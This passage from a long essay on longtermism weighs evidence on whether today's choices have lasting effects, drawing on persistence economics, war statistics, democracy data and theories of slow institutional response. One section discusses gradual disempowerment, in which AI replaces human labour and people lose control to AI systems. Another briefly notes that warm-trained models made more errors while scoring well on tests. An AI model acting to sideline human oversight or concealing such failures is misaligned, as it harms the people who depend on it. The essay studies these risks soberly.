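Thorstad allows for exceptions, and the main one is the Space Guard Survey, an American programme that has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. It qualifies because extinction is lasting, astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead, and Congress knew what the money would achieve. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, takes the lowest estimate of future lives (10¹³), and puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life. This seems to leave out the chance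 of an impact, which Thorstad gives as once in 6,000 centuries. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, several times what the best health charities need to save one. The survey is more cost-effective than those charities only if the expected number of future people is at least around ten times larger, as it is in most of the estimates Thorstad cites.

Some philosophers think this exception concedes too much. They argue that anyone deciding where to donate could fund asteroid detection, so if that does more good than the best health charity, long-run effects dominate every decision about where to donate. The argument is right, but the 95% figure suggests that much of the cheap work on large asteroids has already been done. Most people who worry about the far future would in any case rather spend the money on AI, where the evidence is far thinner.

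Thorstad's AI examples are efforts that may have backfired. Effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more cautious. In late 2023 the movement's allies lost their seats on OpenAI's board, and the money may simply have helped build dangerous systems faster. Lobbying for limits on chip exports to China may have worsened relations between China and the United States, the two countries best placed to agree on rules for AI.

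Thorstad also poses a dilemma for people who think extinction is likely. If the risk stays high in every century, preventing one catastrophe mostly leaves people to face the next. Let *s* be the chance of surviving each century. The expected number of future centuries is then *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + …, or *s*/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 80%, this is four centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely raises it to five. The gain is one century whatever the value of *s*, which matters a lot to the people alive at the time but is not astronomical.

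The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will fall, a view known as the *time of perils*. If the present danger is 20% and each later century carries a risk of only 0.1%, removing the present danger adds about 200 centuries to the expected length of the future. Tarsney considers this view plausible but speculative, and points out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the risks that most worry people today.

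In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest that the case for weighing very long-term effects may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. This seems to conflict with Tarsney's view that institutional changes fade faster than survival does, but both can be right, since the effects of a government's decision may last much longer than those of one person's donation without lasting for ever.

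­

### What history shows

Economists have looked for old events that still affect people today. In Peru, Spanish rulers ran a forced mining labour system called the *mita* from 1573 to 1812. According to MIT News, it required 200 communities to send one-seventh of their workers to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares places just inside the boundary of the area subject to the *mita* with places just outside it, which should otherwise have been much alike. Almost two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

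Nathan Nunn's 2008 study of Africa's slave trades combined shipping records with records of enslaved people's origins to estimate how many people each of 52 countries lost. The countries that lost the most, relative to their size, tend to be poorer today. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) studied the effects of an older practice, farming with ploughs. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so men did more of the farming in societies that used ploughs. Descendants of those societies now tend to have less equal views about gender, and fewer of the women work outside the home.

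The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that such studies can support their conclusions. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, so a map of 52 countries contains much less independent information than 52 coin tosses. Two unrelated things that both vary smoothly from north to south will also appear connected. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly added basic controls for such geographical trends to 25 well-known studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

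In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) use a simulation to show how easily false results arise. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value, drawn from separate patterns of random noise in which nearby towns had similar values. Then they tested for a link between the two. Researchers usually accept a link when a measure of its strength, the *t*-statistic, is above about 2, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. The *t*-statistic passed that threshold in 38% of the simulations and was above 4 in 8%.

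Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies. The table gives the *p*-value for three of them. A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, and researchers normally look for one below 0.05.

| Study | Observations | As first specified | With simple geographical trends | With Conley and Kelly's full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mining labour in Peru | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
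| Slave trades | 52 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| The plough | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

Only two of the 30 studies, one of them on the Spanish Inquisition, still had a p-value below 0.05 after the full correction. That correction is cautious. For the slave trades, a less cautious method that Conley and Kelly consider adequate in that case gives a p-value of 0.09.

They do not claim to have disproved any of the studies. They write that past events may matter enormously or hardly at all, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, accepts that researchers often misattribute effects or search through their data until something looks significant, but questions the validity of the critiques and concludes that persistence is real. Voth would rather see research on how persistence works and when it breaks down. Since then the two camps have moved closer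 on method. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software that tests and corrects for one severe form of the geographical problem.

Thorstad cites Kelly's work as a reason to doubt that effects last, but it is a weaker reason than it looks, because data too noisy to confirm a lasting effect are also too noisy to rule one out. Even if Dell's result is exactly right, it covers too short a period to show whether effects last over the very long run. If 0.1% of differences disappear each year, 82% survive two centuries, and if 0.01% disappear each year, 98% do. No study of this kind could distinguish those rates, yet they lie on opposite sides of the break-even point in Tarsney's model with space settlement.

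History suggests that it is unusual for effects to fade at a rate near zero. The plough and the slave trades are famous partly because so few other candidates for such lasting effects exist, and both had enormous effects at the time. Anyone arguing that the effects of a decision about AI will last ten thousand years therefore has to explain why AI is different.

### Is this an unusually influential time?

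MacAskill's recent work argues that AI is different, but his earlier paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) argued against the idea that people today can do more good with a given amount of money or effort than people at any other time could. If they can't, someone who cares about the far future might do better to save the money and let later generations spend it. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most decisive.

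MacAskill's main argument starts from the number of possible centuries. Suppose, for example, that civilisation lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. To raise that chance to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill doubted that arguments about AI or extinction were anywhere near that reliable.

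He also argued that people have become better able to shape the long run because they have learned so much. An English merchant in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have known nothing of nuclear weapons or AI, and might well have spent his money on religious wars. If knowledge keeps growing, today's efforts may look just as ill-informed to people in 2400.

Ord objected to the starting point, arguing that early centuries should get more weight than late ones. Events such as extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, and they end the period in which anyone could have much influence. If an event has not happened in *n* periods, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next one. Counting the roughly 2,000 centuries in which modern humans have existed gives about 1 in 2,000, and counting only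 the hundred or so since farming began gives about 1 in 100. The choice of when to start counting is arbitrary, but either figure takes much less evidence to overcome than 1 in 10,000.

Others reply that this century differs from most. Economic growth of 2% a year, kept up for 10,000 years, would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe by most estimates. Growth can therefore continue at today's pace for only a short stretch of history. Humanity also still lives on one planet, where a single disaster or government could affect everyone. Both facts make it less odd to think that the effects of today's choices might last, though neither proves that they will.

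The dispute matters less for premise 1 than it seems to, because a century could rank five-hundredth out of 10,000 and still include decisions with very lasting effects. MacAskill was addressing the strongest claim, that no other time matters more, and he wrote before any AI system could do a task that takes a skilled programmer a day. He later estimated that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, which is compatible with a later century mattering even more. But his argument from growing knowledge still gives some reason to leave later generations able to correct what this one decides.

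### Could AI bring the rate close to zero?

How often the effects of past choices were erased depended on causes such as the death of rulers, rebellion and invasion. If AI-enforced institutions could remove most of those causes, the historical record would be a poor guide to the future. These institutions would also prevent a defeated rival's rules from being adopted later. If two powers would each have made their own rules permanent, the difference made by which one won would last as long as the winner's rules did.

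AI could also first raise the rate at which the effects of today's choices are erased. If AI compressed a century of change into a decade, and the chance of erasure depended on how much changed rather than how much time passed, a yearly rate of 1% would become about 10%. A law passed in 2026 would then have roughly a 37% chance of still making a difference at the end of that decade.

How long today's decisions last on average depends heavily on the probability of lock-in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a decade of upheaval like this is followed by very stable institutions, with a yearly rate of erasure of 0.01%, and that otherwise the rate stays at 1% throughout. A decision made today then lasts about 3,700 years on average in the first case and 100 years in the second, or about 460 years overall. Around four-fifths of that overall average comes from the lock-in case. Someone who thinks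 the chance of lock-in is 1 in 1,000 gets an overall average of about 104 years, and can more or less ignore the possibility.

So people who agree about nearly all of history can still disagree completely about premise 1. Evidence about AI itself would change their minds, especially evidence on whether developers can build systems whose goals stay fixed as they learn, and whether any group is likely to gain enough power to use them this way. Past treaties and empires provide little evidence on either question.

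If the rate can't fall that far, decisions that matter mainly because their effects would be permanent would lose most of their importance. Examples include what to write into a constitution that AI systems would enforce and how to divide up other star systems. Decisions that affect the risk of human extinction would still matter a great deal, since nobody can reverse an extinction. Decisions that affect whether people lose control to AI systems would too, if only for the sake of everyone alive at the time.

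Ordinary safety measures would keep most of their value too. If a rule prevents 1,000 deaths a year and has a 1% chance each year of becoming irrelevant, it prevents 100,000 deaths on average. If the yearly chance is 5%, it prevents 20,000.

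## Can progress and stability be taken for granted?

A choice with lasting effects can still matter little if things will go well whichever option people pick. The argument therefore also needs premise 2, that good outcomes are not the default. Someone who has lived in a rich country since 1945 has some reason to doubt this premise, because incomes rose, nobody started a third world war, and democracy spread for much of that time, though these trends are not equally secure.

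### Growth

Sustained economic growth is only about two centuries old, and earlier bursts of growth ended. Song China (960–1279) had paper money, printed books, gunpowder weapons and a large iron industry. Yet the average person in China was probably no richer in 1800 than in 1100.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worried that modern growth could end too, and at a bad time. He compared humanity to a climber without ropes, who can't stay safe by stopping halfway up the cliff. If people stopped inventing things when they had weapons that could end civilisation but no good defences against them, they would face the same danger every year. Even a small yearly risk would probably lead to catastrophe if the stagnation lasted long enough.

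The main evidence for this worry comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The density of computer chips has long doubled about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an early version of a study by Bloom and colleagues, reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry (each researcher's contribution to the growth rate) falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern across a range of industries, products and firms.

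Productivity in this sense measures only percentage growth, and a doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling did in 1971, so the fall in productivity doesn't mean that researchers have become worse at their jobs. If research effort stopped rising, growth would slow gradually. For example, if chip density were growing by 35% a year and the number of researchers then stayed fixed, growth would fall to about 21% a year after ten years and 12% after thirty, assuming that productivity depends on how far chips have already advanced.

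Research effort can't keep doubling for long if it depends on people, since birth rates are falling in most of the world. AI could remove that limit, because a company can add AI researchers by adding chips. MacAskill noted this possibility in his 2022 book, and his later forecast with Moorhouse depends on it. Now that AI systems can finish a day's programming work, a long stagnation looks less likely than it did then. AI might still use up the easier ideas quickly, and running experiments and building factories takes time however many researchers there are. Even so, growth in output, regardless of who benefits, is probably the most secure of these trends.

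### Peace

Peace is harder to judge because large wars are rare. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined, including war, murder, slavery and torture. The most disputed part of the book concerns the *Long Peace*, the steep drop in wars among great powers and developed states since 1945.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether luck could explain a drop like this, using records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which put it in the top quarter. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The apparent improvement is big, but the second figure comes from only five wars.

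Clauset simulated alternative histories that kept the real starting dates of the wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, so the chance that any given war would be large never changed. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years had no more than five large wars. A lull like the Long Peace is therefore quite likely to occur at some point even if nothing has improved.

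The 62% is the chance of such a lull anywhere in the 181 years. For a 64-year stretch picked in advance, the chance is only about 15% if large wars arrive at random at their average rate. Someone who thinks 1945 was an obvious turning point, because of nuclear weapons and the United Nations, may find the lower figure more relevant. It is still well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

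Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern of peace would need to continue for about a century beyond 2003 before this kind of test could distinguish it from luck. His earlier paper, quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), gave a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the date would have come only a few decades sooner.

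World wars are rarer still, so decades without one are even weaker evidence about the risk. In Clauset's model, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one is about 60%. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance would be about 78%. The absence of such a war is only 1.3 times as likely if the risk halved as if it stayed the same, so it should barely change anyone's view of whether the world became much safer.

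Besides counting wars, Pinker points out in *Fooled by Belligerence*, his answer to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, that countries also cut conscription, shortened military service, spent a smaller share of their income on arms and almost stopped conquering territory. Clauset's test doesn't measure any of these changes. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset accepted that democracy, alliances and trade seem to reduce the risk of war, and said his results only limit how large the effect can have been. Pinker never claimed that a major war had become impossible, and he accepts that the worst imaginable war would do more damage than before. But some of his evidence is now weaker, because Russia has tried to conquer much of Ukraine and several European countries have brought back conscription.

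Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and concluded that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars. The date is quite uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also lists 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was gloomier. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his book *Only the Dead*, which finds that the rate at which conflicts began, leaving aside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. He found no fall in the chance that a small war grows into a huge one. According to Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that if people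 keep fighting fifty wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He thought alliances of like-minded countries kept the peace among their members but made war between rival blocs more likely.

Recent conflict figures don't support optimism. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023, and 65 conflicts that involved at least one state. Both numbers are the highest since records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Two bad years don't prove a trend, but neither do several good decades, and the world has far more people and more states than it had in 1946. Still, anyone who cites the Long Peace as a reason to expect continued peace now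 has to explain these years too.

### Near-misses, and who is left to count them

Wars that almost happened can be more informative than quiet years. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any launch. The alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war.

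The fact that people have had nuclear weapons for eighty years without a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk is low, because if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make this point about disasters that would destroy the Earth in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. Observers can only live in places that have been lucky so far, so their survival can't show that such disasters are rare.

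*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that 200 planets have observers, and that a certain kind of catastrophe strikes half of them, leaving observers on only 10 of those 100. Of the 110 planets that still have observers, only 10, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%.

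The effect is weaker for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors, and it hardly applies to wars like those Clauset counted. Still, it makes the absence of past catastrophes poor evidence that the very worst outcomes are unlikely. Near-misses are better evidence because people survive to report them, but estimating a probability from them requires guessing how often a false alarm would lead to a launch.

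### Democracy and collapse

Democracy is the trend that has most clearly reversed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's population, and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. The report comes from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that scores countries on elections, civil liberties and limits on executive power, with the help of thousands of experts.

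How bad the decline looks depends on how one averages the scores:

| How countries count | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2012 | 10% | as in 1995 |
| By population | 2003 | 30% | as in 1978 |
| By size of economy | 2000 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

A few large countries, especially India and the United States, explain much of the difference. For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy, although its scores for American elections have stayed stable so far. The average country has lost much less, and most regions are still more democratic than they were fifty years ago if every country counts equally. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. According to Re: Russia, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, one of the report's writers, has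 observed that today's decline is slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century. Experts' scores involve judgement, so small yearly changes mean little, but a decline this long is hard to dismiss.

Whole states also collapse. Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk, examines more than 400 societies over 5,000 years in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that large states grew by letting a few people dominate the rest, for instance by seizing stored grain. In his account, these states weakened as elites took more and fought each other for status, until a drought, epidemic or invasion they might once have survived brought them down.

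Kemp does not think collapse was always a disaster for ordinary people. After the western Roman Empire fell, many people seem to have become taller and healthier, perhaps because they no longer paid its taxes. So a stable empire can be worse for most of its subjects than what replaces it. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than past ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves without global trade. This can only be a forecast, since no past collapse involved a society that was both worldwide and industrial.

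### What people have recovered from

The best evidence that progress and stability are resilient is that societies have recovered from past disasters. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, and European civilisation continued. Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered from the atomic bombings. Around 1800, about two in five children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. Average income per person has grown more than tenfold over the same period. Two world wars, the Great Depression and the 1918 influenza pandemic interrupted these gains in health and income but did not end them.

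This is strong evidence that people can recover from terrible events, but weaker evidence about events that would strike everywhere at once, since the rest of Japan helped to rebuild Hiroshima. The averages also hide cases where gains in one kind of safety came with losses in another. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, looked at violent deaths by century and found that a greater risk of violence on a huge scale had largely, though probably not fully, offset the fall in everyday violence.

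Some recoveries also depended on people's labour being needed. English workers' wages rose substantially after the Black Death because landlords were short of labour and had to compete for it. If landlords had been able to buy machines that did the same work, survivors would have had much less bargaining power.

### If institutions stopped needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take away this kind of bargaining power everywhere. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because economies and governments can't run without their work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

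The process could start with ordinary competition. A firm that replaces expensive staff with cheap AI gains an advantage over its rivals, so they do the same. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If wages shrink as a share of the economy, most households lose their main income and much of their influence as customers.

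A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. Some oil-rich states already work a little like this. Their rulers tax people lightly, use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and can ignore everyone else. Even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, who might refuse to shoot, but AI could replace those soldiers too.

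Culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs that badly damage the communities that hold them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read and watch, a harmful belief could keep spreading no matter how badly its believers fared.

Democratic governments could step in, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because people would then rely on the state for their living just when it no longer needed them. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if AI systems never sought power and always followed their instructions.

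The result may not look like a disaster at first. If, for example, people's total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, everyone could be better off, but people's share of all income would fall to a tenth of what it was, and most of the economy would serve something other than people. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

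The strongest objection, made in the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest that money for them, and governments could tax it. On this view, the process would make a small number of people extremely powerful, but it would not disempower everyone unless the AI systems were also misaligned. It is hard to see why presidents and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had honest and very capable AI advisers.

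In *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors replies that formal ownership may not continue to give owners real power. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's forces fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. A further reply is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who live entirely on investments would therefore depend much more on the state to protect them.

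The ownership objection seems right that competition alone would not disempower literally everyone. But for people who own almost nothing, the outcome might be much the same as if it did. Oil states are only a partial guide to how likely that outcome is. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norway also still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

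Relying on AI is also different from losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats dependence as only a possible path to disempowerment. The important questions are whether people can still challenge important decisions and change how they use AI, and whether any loss of that ability is permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one leave out resistance. In these scenarios every reaction makes matters worse, but real societies organise against changes they dislike, and may do so before the technology arrives. This resistance makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not make the future more stable, because Jedlička expects it to bring serious social conflict.

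*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait, because if the change takes years, people will be able to study it as it happens and respond with the help of better AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change from the start, for example by tracking labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measurements would help only if governments acted on them early enough. Strikes, votes and tax revolts work best while employers and governments still need people, and people might have lost much of that leverage by the time the problem was obvious to everyone.

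## Why do institutions respond late?

Early signs that people are losing influence would help only if someone acted on them, and premise 3 of the argument is that institutions tend to act late. A hypothetical fraud shows how the delay can build up. Criminals use AI agents to phone people who are about to buy a house. The agent imitates the voice of the buyer's lawyer, uses details of the purchase from stolen emails, and asks the buyer to send the deposit to a new account. In January, an investigator at one bank warns the police, but four and a half years pass before a measure stops most of the fraud.

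| Stage | What happens in the example | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Police and banks connect scattered cases | 8 |
| Agreeing that it is a problem | Parliament holds a hearing | 10 |
| Deciding | Parliament passes a law that makes banks hold large payments to new accounts for a day and refund more of what victims lose | 18 |
| Putting into effect | The regulator writes detailed rules, and banks change their software | 12 |
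| Taking effect | Bank staff learn to use the hold, and losses fall | 6 |

The durations are invented too, and real stages often overlap, but the example shows why faster lawmaking may not help much. If parliament took half as long to decide, the response lag would only fall from 54 months to 45.

### Noticing

The investigator has seen eleven cases. Other banks and police forces have a few each, which they record as ordinary payment fraud because their forms have no box for a copied voice, so nobody has enough cases to see a pattern.

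Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, distinguish two costs. Information costs are the effort of finding out what a decision requires. Cognitive costs arise when people don't realise there is a decision to make. The police could have found the pattern in a week by asking every bank about copied voices, but they had no reason to ask.

Institutions respond late to AI partly because they lack information about its harms. Developers often don't publish the results of their internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that AI scams are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or harmful they are. Other harms appear only after a model is released. In one study they cite, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe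 medical advice, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

Officials also want proof before they act, which is reasonable because many early warnings turn out to be wrong. But if the proof has to be a national statistic, someone must first start collecting it. Nobody knows how long problems usually go unnoticed, since researchers can study only the ones that someone eventually noticed.

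### Agreeing that it is a problem

By September the police have counted 900 cases. The banks blame careless customers, and ministers are busy with a hospital strike. Parliament takes up the issue ten months later, after a famous footballer loses his deposit.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain such jumps with a theory called *punctuated equilibrium*. Institutions can attend to only a few issues at a time, so policy on most issues hardly changes until they get attention, and then it may change a lot. American Social Security is one of their examples. Congress made only two minor changes to it between 1939 and 1950, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform. Members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, as attention shifted to other matters. The reform Congress passed in 1950 raised benefits by 77%.

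Jones and his co-authors compare this delay to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together until the pressure is too great. Suppose the pressure for change grows by one unit a year and an institution acts only when the pressure reaches ten units. Policy then stands still for nine years and changes by ten units in the tenth.

To look for this pattern in real data, they used a statistic called *kurtosis*, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. For *n* changes *x* with mean μ, it is

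*k* = [Σ(*x* − μ)⁴ / *n*] ÷ [Σ(*x* − μ)² / *n*]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the ten-year illustration has a kurtosis of about 8. In the American data, average kurtosis was about 6 for elections, share prices and news coverage, 23 for activity in and around government (such as hearings and new laws), and 72 for federal budgets. A policy that changed in only one of 74 years would also have a kurtosis of 72.

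Voters and investors can act without waiting for an institution to agree, so Jones and colleagues attribute the kurtosis above 3 in elections and markets mostly to limited attention. The much higher figures for laws and budgets suggest that institutions add friction. Laws have a slightly lower kurtosis than the hearings that come before them, so kurtosis doesn't rise at every stage. But *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction also rises at later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark.

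The pattern of bursts in public budgets seems robust. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, removed several possible artefacts from the American budget data and found only small differences. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn against the more specific claim that budget changes follow a power law. Bursts also don't prove that anyone acted late, because a budget can jump when a war starts. Jones and colleagues could not observe the needs governments were responding to.

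Social media may make attention even more uneven. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that feeds ranked by engagement draw officials' attention to sudden, emotional events and away from slower, more serious risks. Each hurried response then leaves the institution less able to do preventive work. In the fraud example, one footballer got more attention than 900 other victims.

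### Deciding

Once parliament takes up the fraud, several parties have to agree on a law. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a *veto player* as any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A new law in Greece needs only a vote in parliament, while one in the United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override the president.

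Suppose that banks currently refund 20% of what victims lose, and that a party will accept a change only if it brings the figure closer to the one it wants. A party that wants 60% will accept any increase up to 100%, and so will a party that wants 80%. If these two govern together, they can agree on any increase. If they need a third party that wants 30%, they can't go above 40%, and if the third party wants 15%, they can't raise the figure at all. But a third party that wants 70% makes no difference, because it would also accept any increase. The distance between veto players can therefore matter more than their number.

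Tsebelis studied labour laws in sixteen European countries and found that countries passed fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the previous one. He also points to the European Community, where for years any government could block a law. The Single European Act, which came into force in 1987, let a large majority decide on many matters instead. Member states then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The change in voting rules was probably not the only cause, since governments that gave up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market.

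When a legislature is stuck, courts sometimes respond instead. The European Court of Justice pushed integration forward while European governments still had their vetoes, and the US Supreme Court acted on school segregation when Congress had not. In the fraud example, a judge might rule that banks are liable under existing law. Veto players can also be useful because they make good rules harder to repeal.

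Organised interests can make agreement harder still. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people tend to leave the work of getting a shared benefit to others. Pierson (2000) explains in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that laws are such a benefit, because people gain from a law whether or not they helped to pass it. Suppose the fraud law would cost ten banks £8 million a year each and save 20 million customers £5 each. The law is worth passing, because the customers would gain £100 million and the banks would lose £80 million. But only the banks each have enough at stake to justify paying a lobbyist.

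Large groups do sometimes organise. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research, which found 58 American voluntary associations that had each at some point enrolled at least 1% of the population, or half that share if they admitted only men or only women. Olson argued that large groups need to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, in order to organise. His theory therefore helps explain why victims of a new fraud have no lobby, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that they never will.

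Politicians may also put off a decision because they fear blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. They keep awkward issues off the agenda or pass them to someone else. A minister who makes banks hold payments will hear from buyers whose purchases fall through, but not from the people the hold protects, because they won't know it protected them.

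Public servants have similar reasons for caution. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. But fear of blame can also speed up a response. After the footballer's case, doing nothing became the riskier choice for the minister, and Weaver includes "jumping on the bandwagon" in his list of tactics.

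### Putting the law into effect, and keeping up

The banks in the example have spent fifteen years building systems that move money in seconds, and shops, landlords and employers now rely on them. To hold some payments for a day, the banks have to change their software and contracts and retrain their staff. Building a hold into the original design would have taken little extra work.

Pierson calls this kind of process *increasing returns*, meaning that each step along a path makes it harder to switch to another. He illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the second has a two in three chance of being red. If both are red, the third has a three in four chance. The first few draws largely settle the final mix, and the thousandth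 hardly affects it.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but a government agency seldom has a rival. A firm can quickly learn from prices that something is wrong, but the results of a policy may take years to appear and may have many possible causes. People also tend to ignore evidence that conflicts with their beliefs about how politics works.

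As evidence, he points out that of the 40 associations in Skocpol's data founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the 1% threshold for at least fifty years. But they may have lasted because they still served their members well, so the figures don't show that switching costs were the reason. Habit is another possible cause of late responses. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws on research in which organisations under uncertainty reuse their routines and look for solutions close to their existing ones. A regulator with a rulebook for card fraud, for example, would probably start by adapting it.

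The law takes effect three years after parliament began to write it. Suppose it was drafted to cover all of the fraud, but each year a fifth of the fraud it still covers moves to methods outside its wording, such as video calls from invented officials. By the time the law takes effect, it covers only about half of the fraud.

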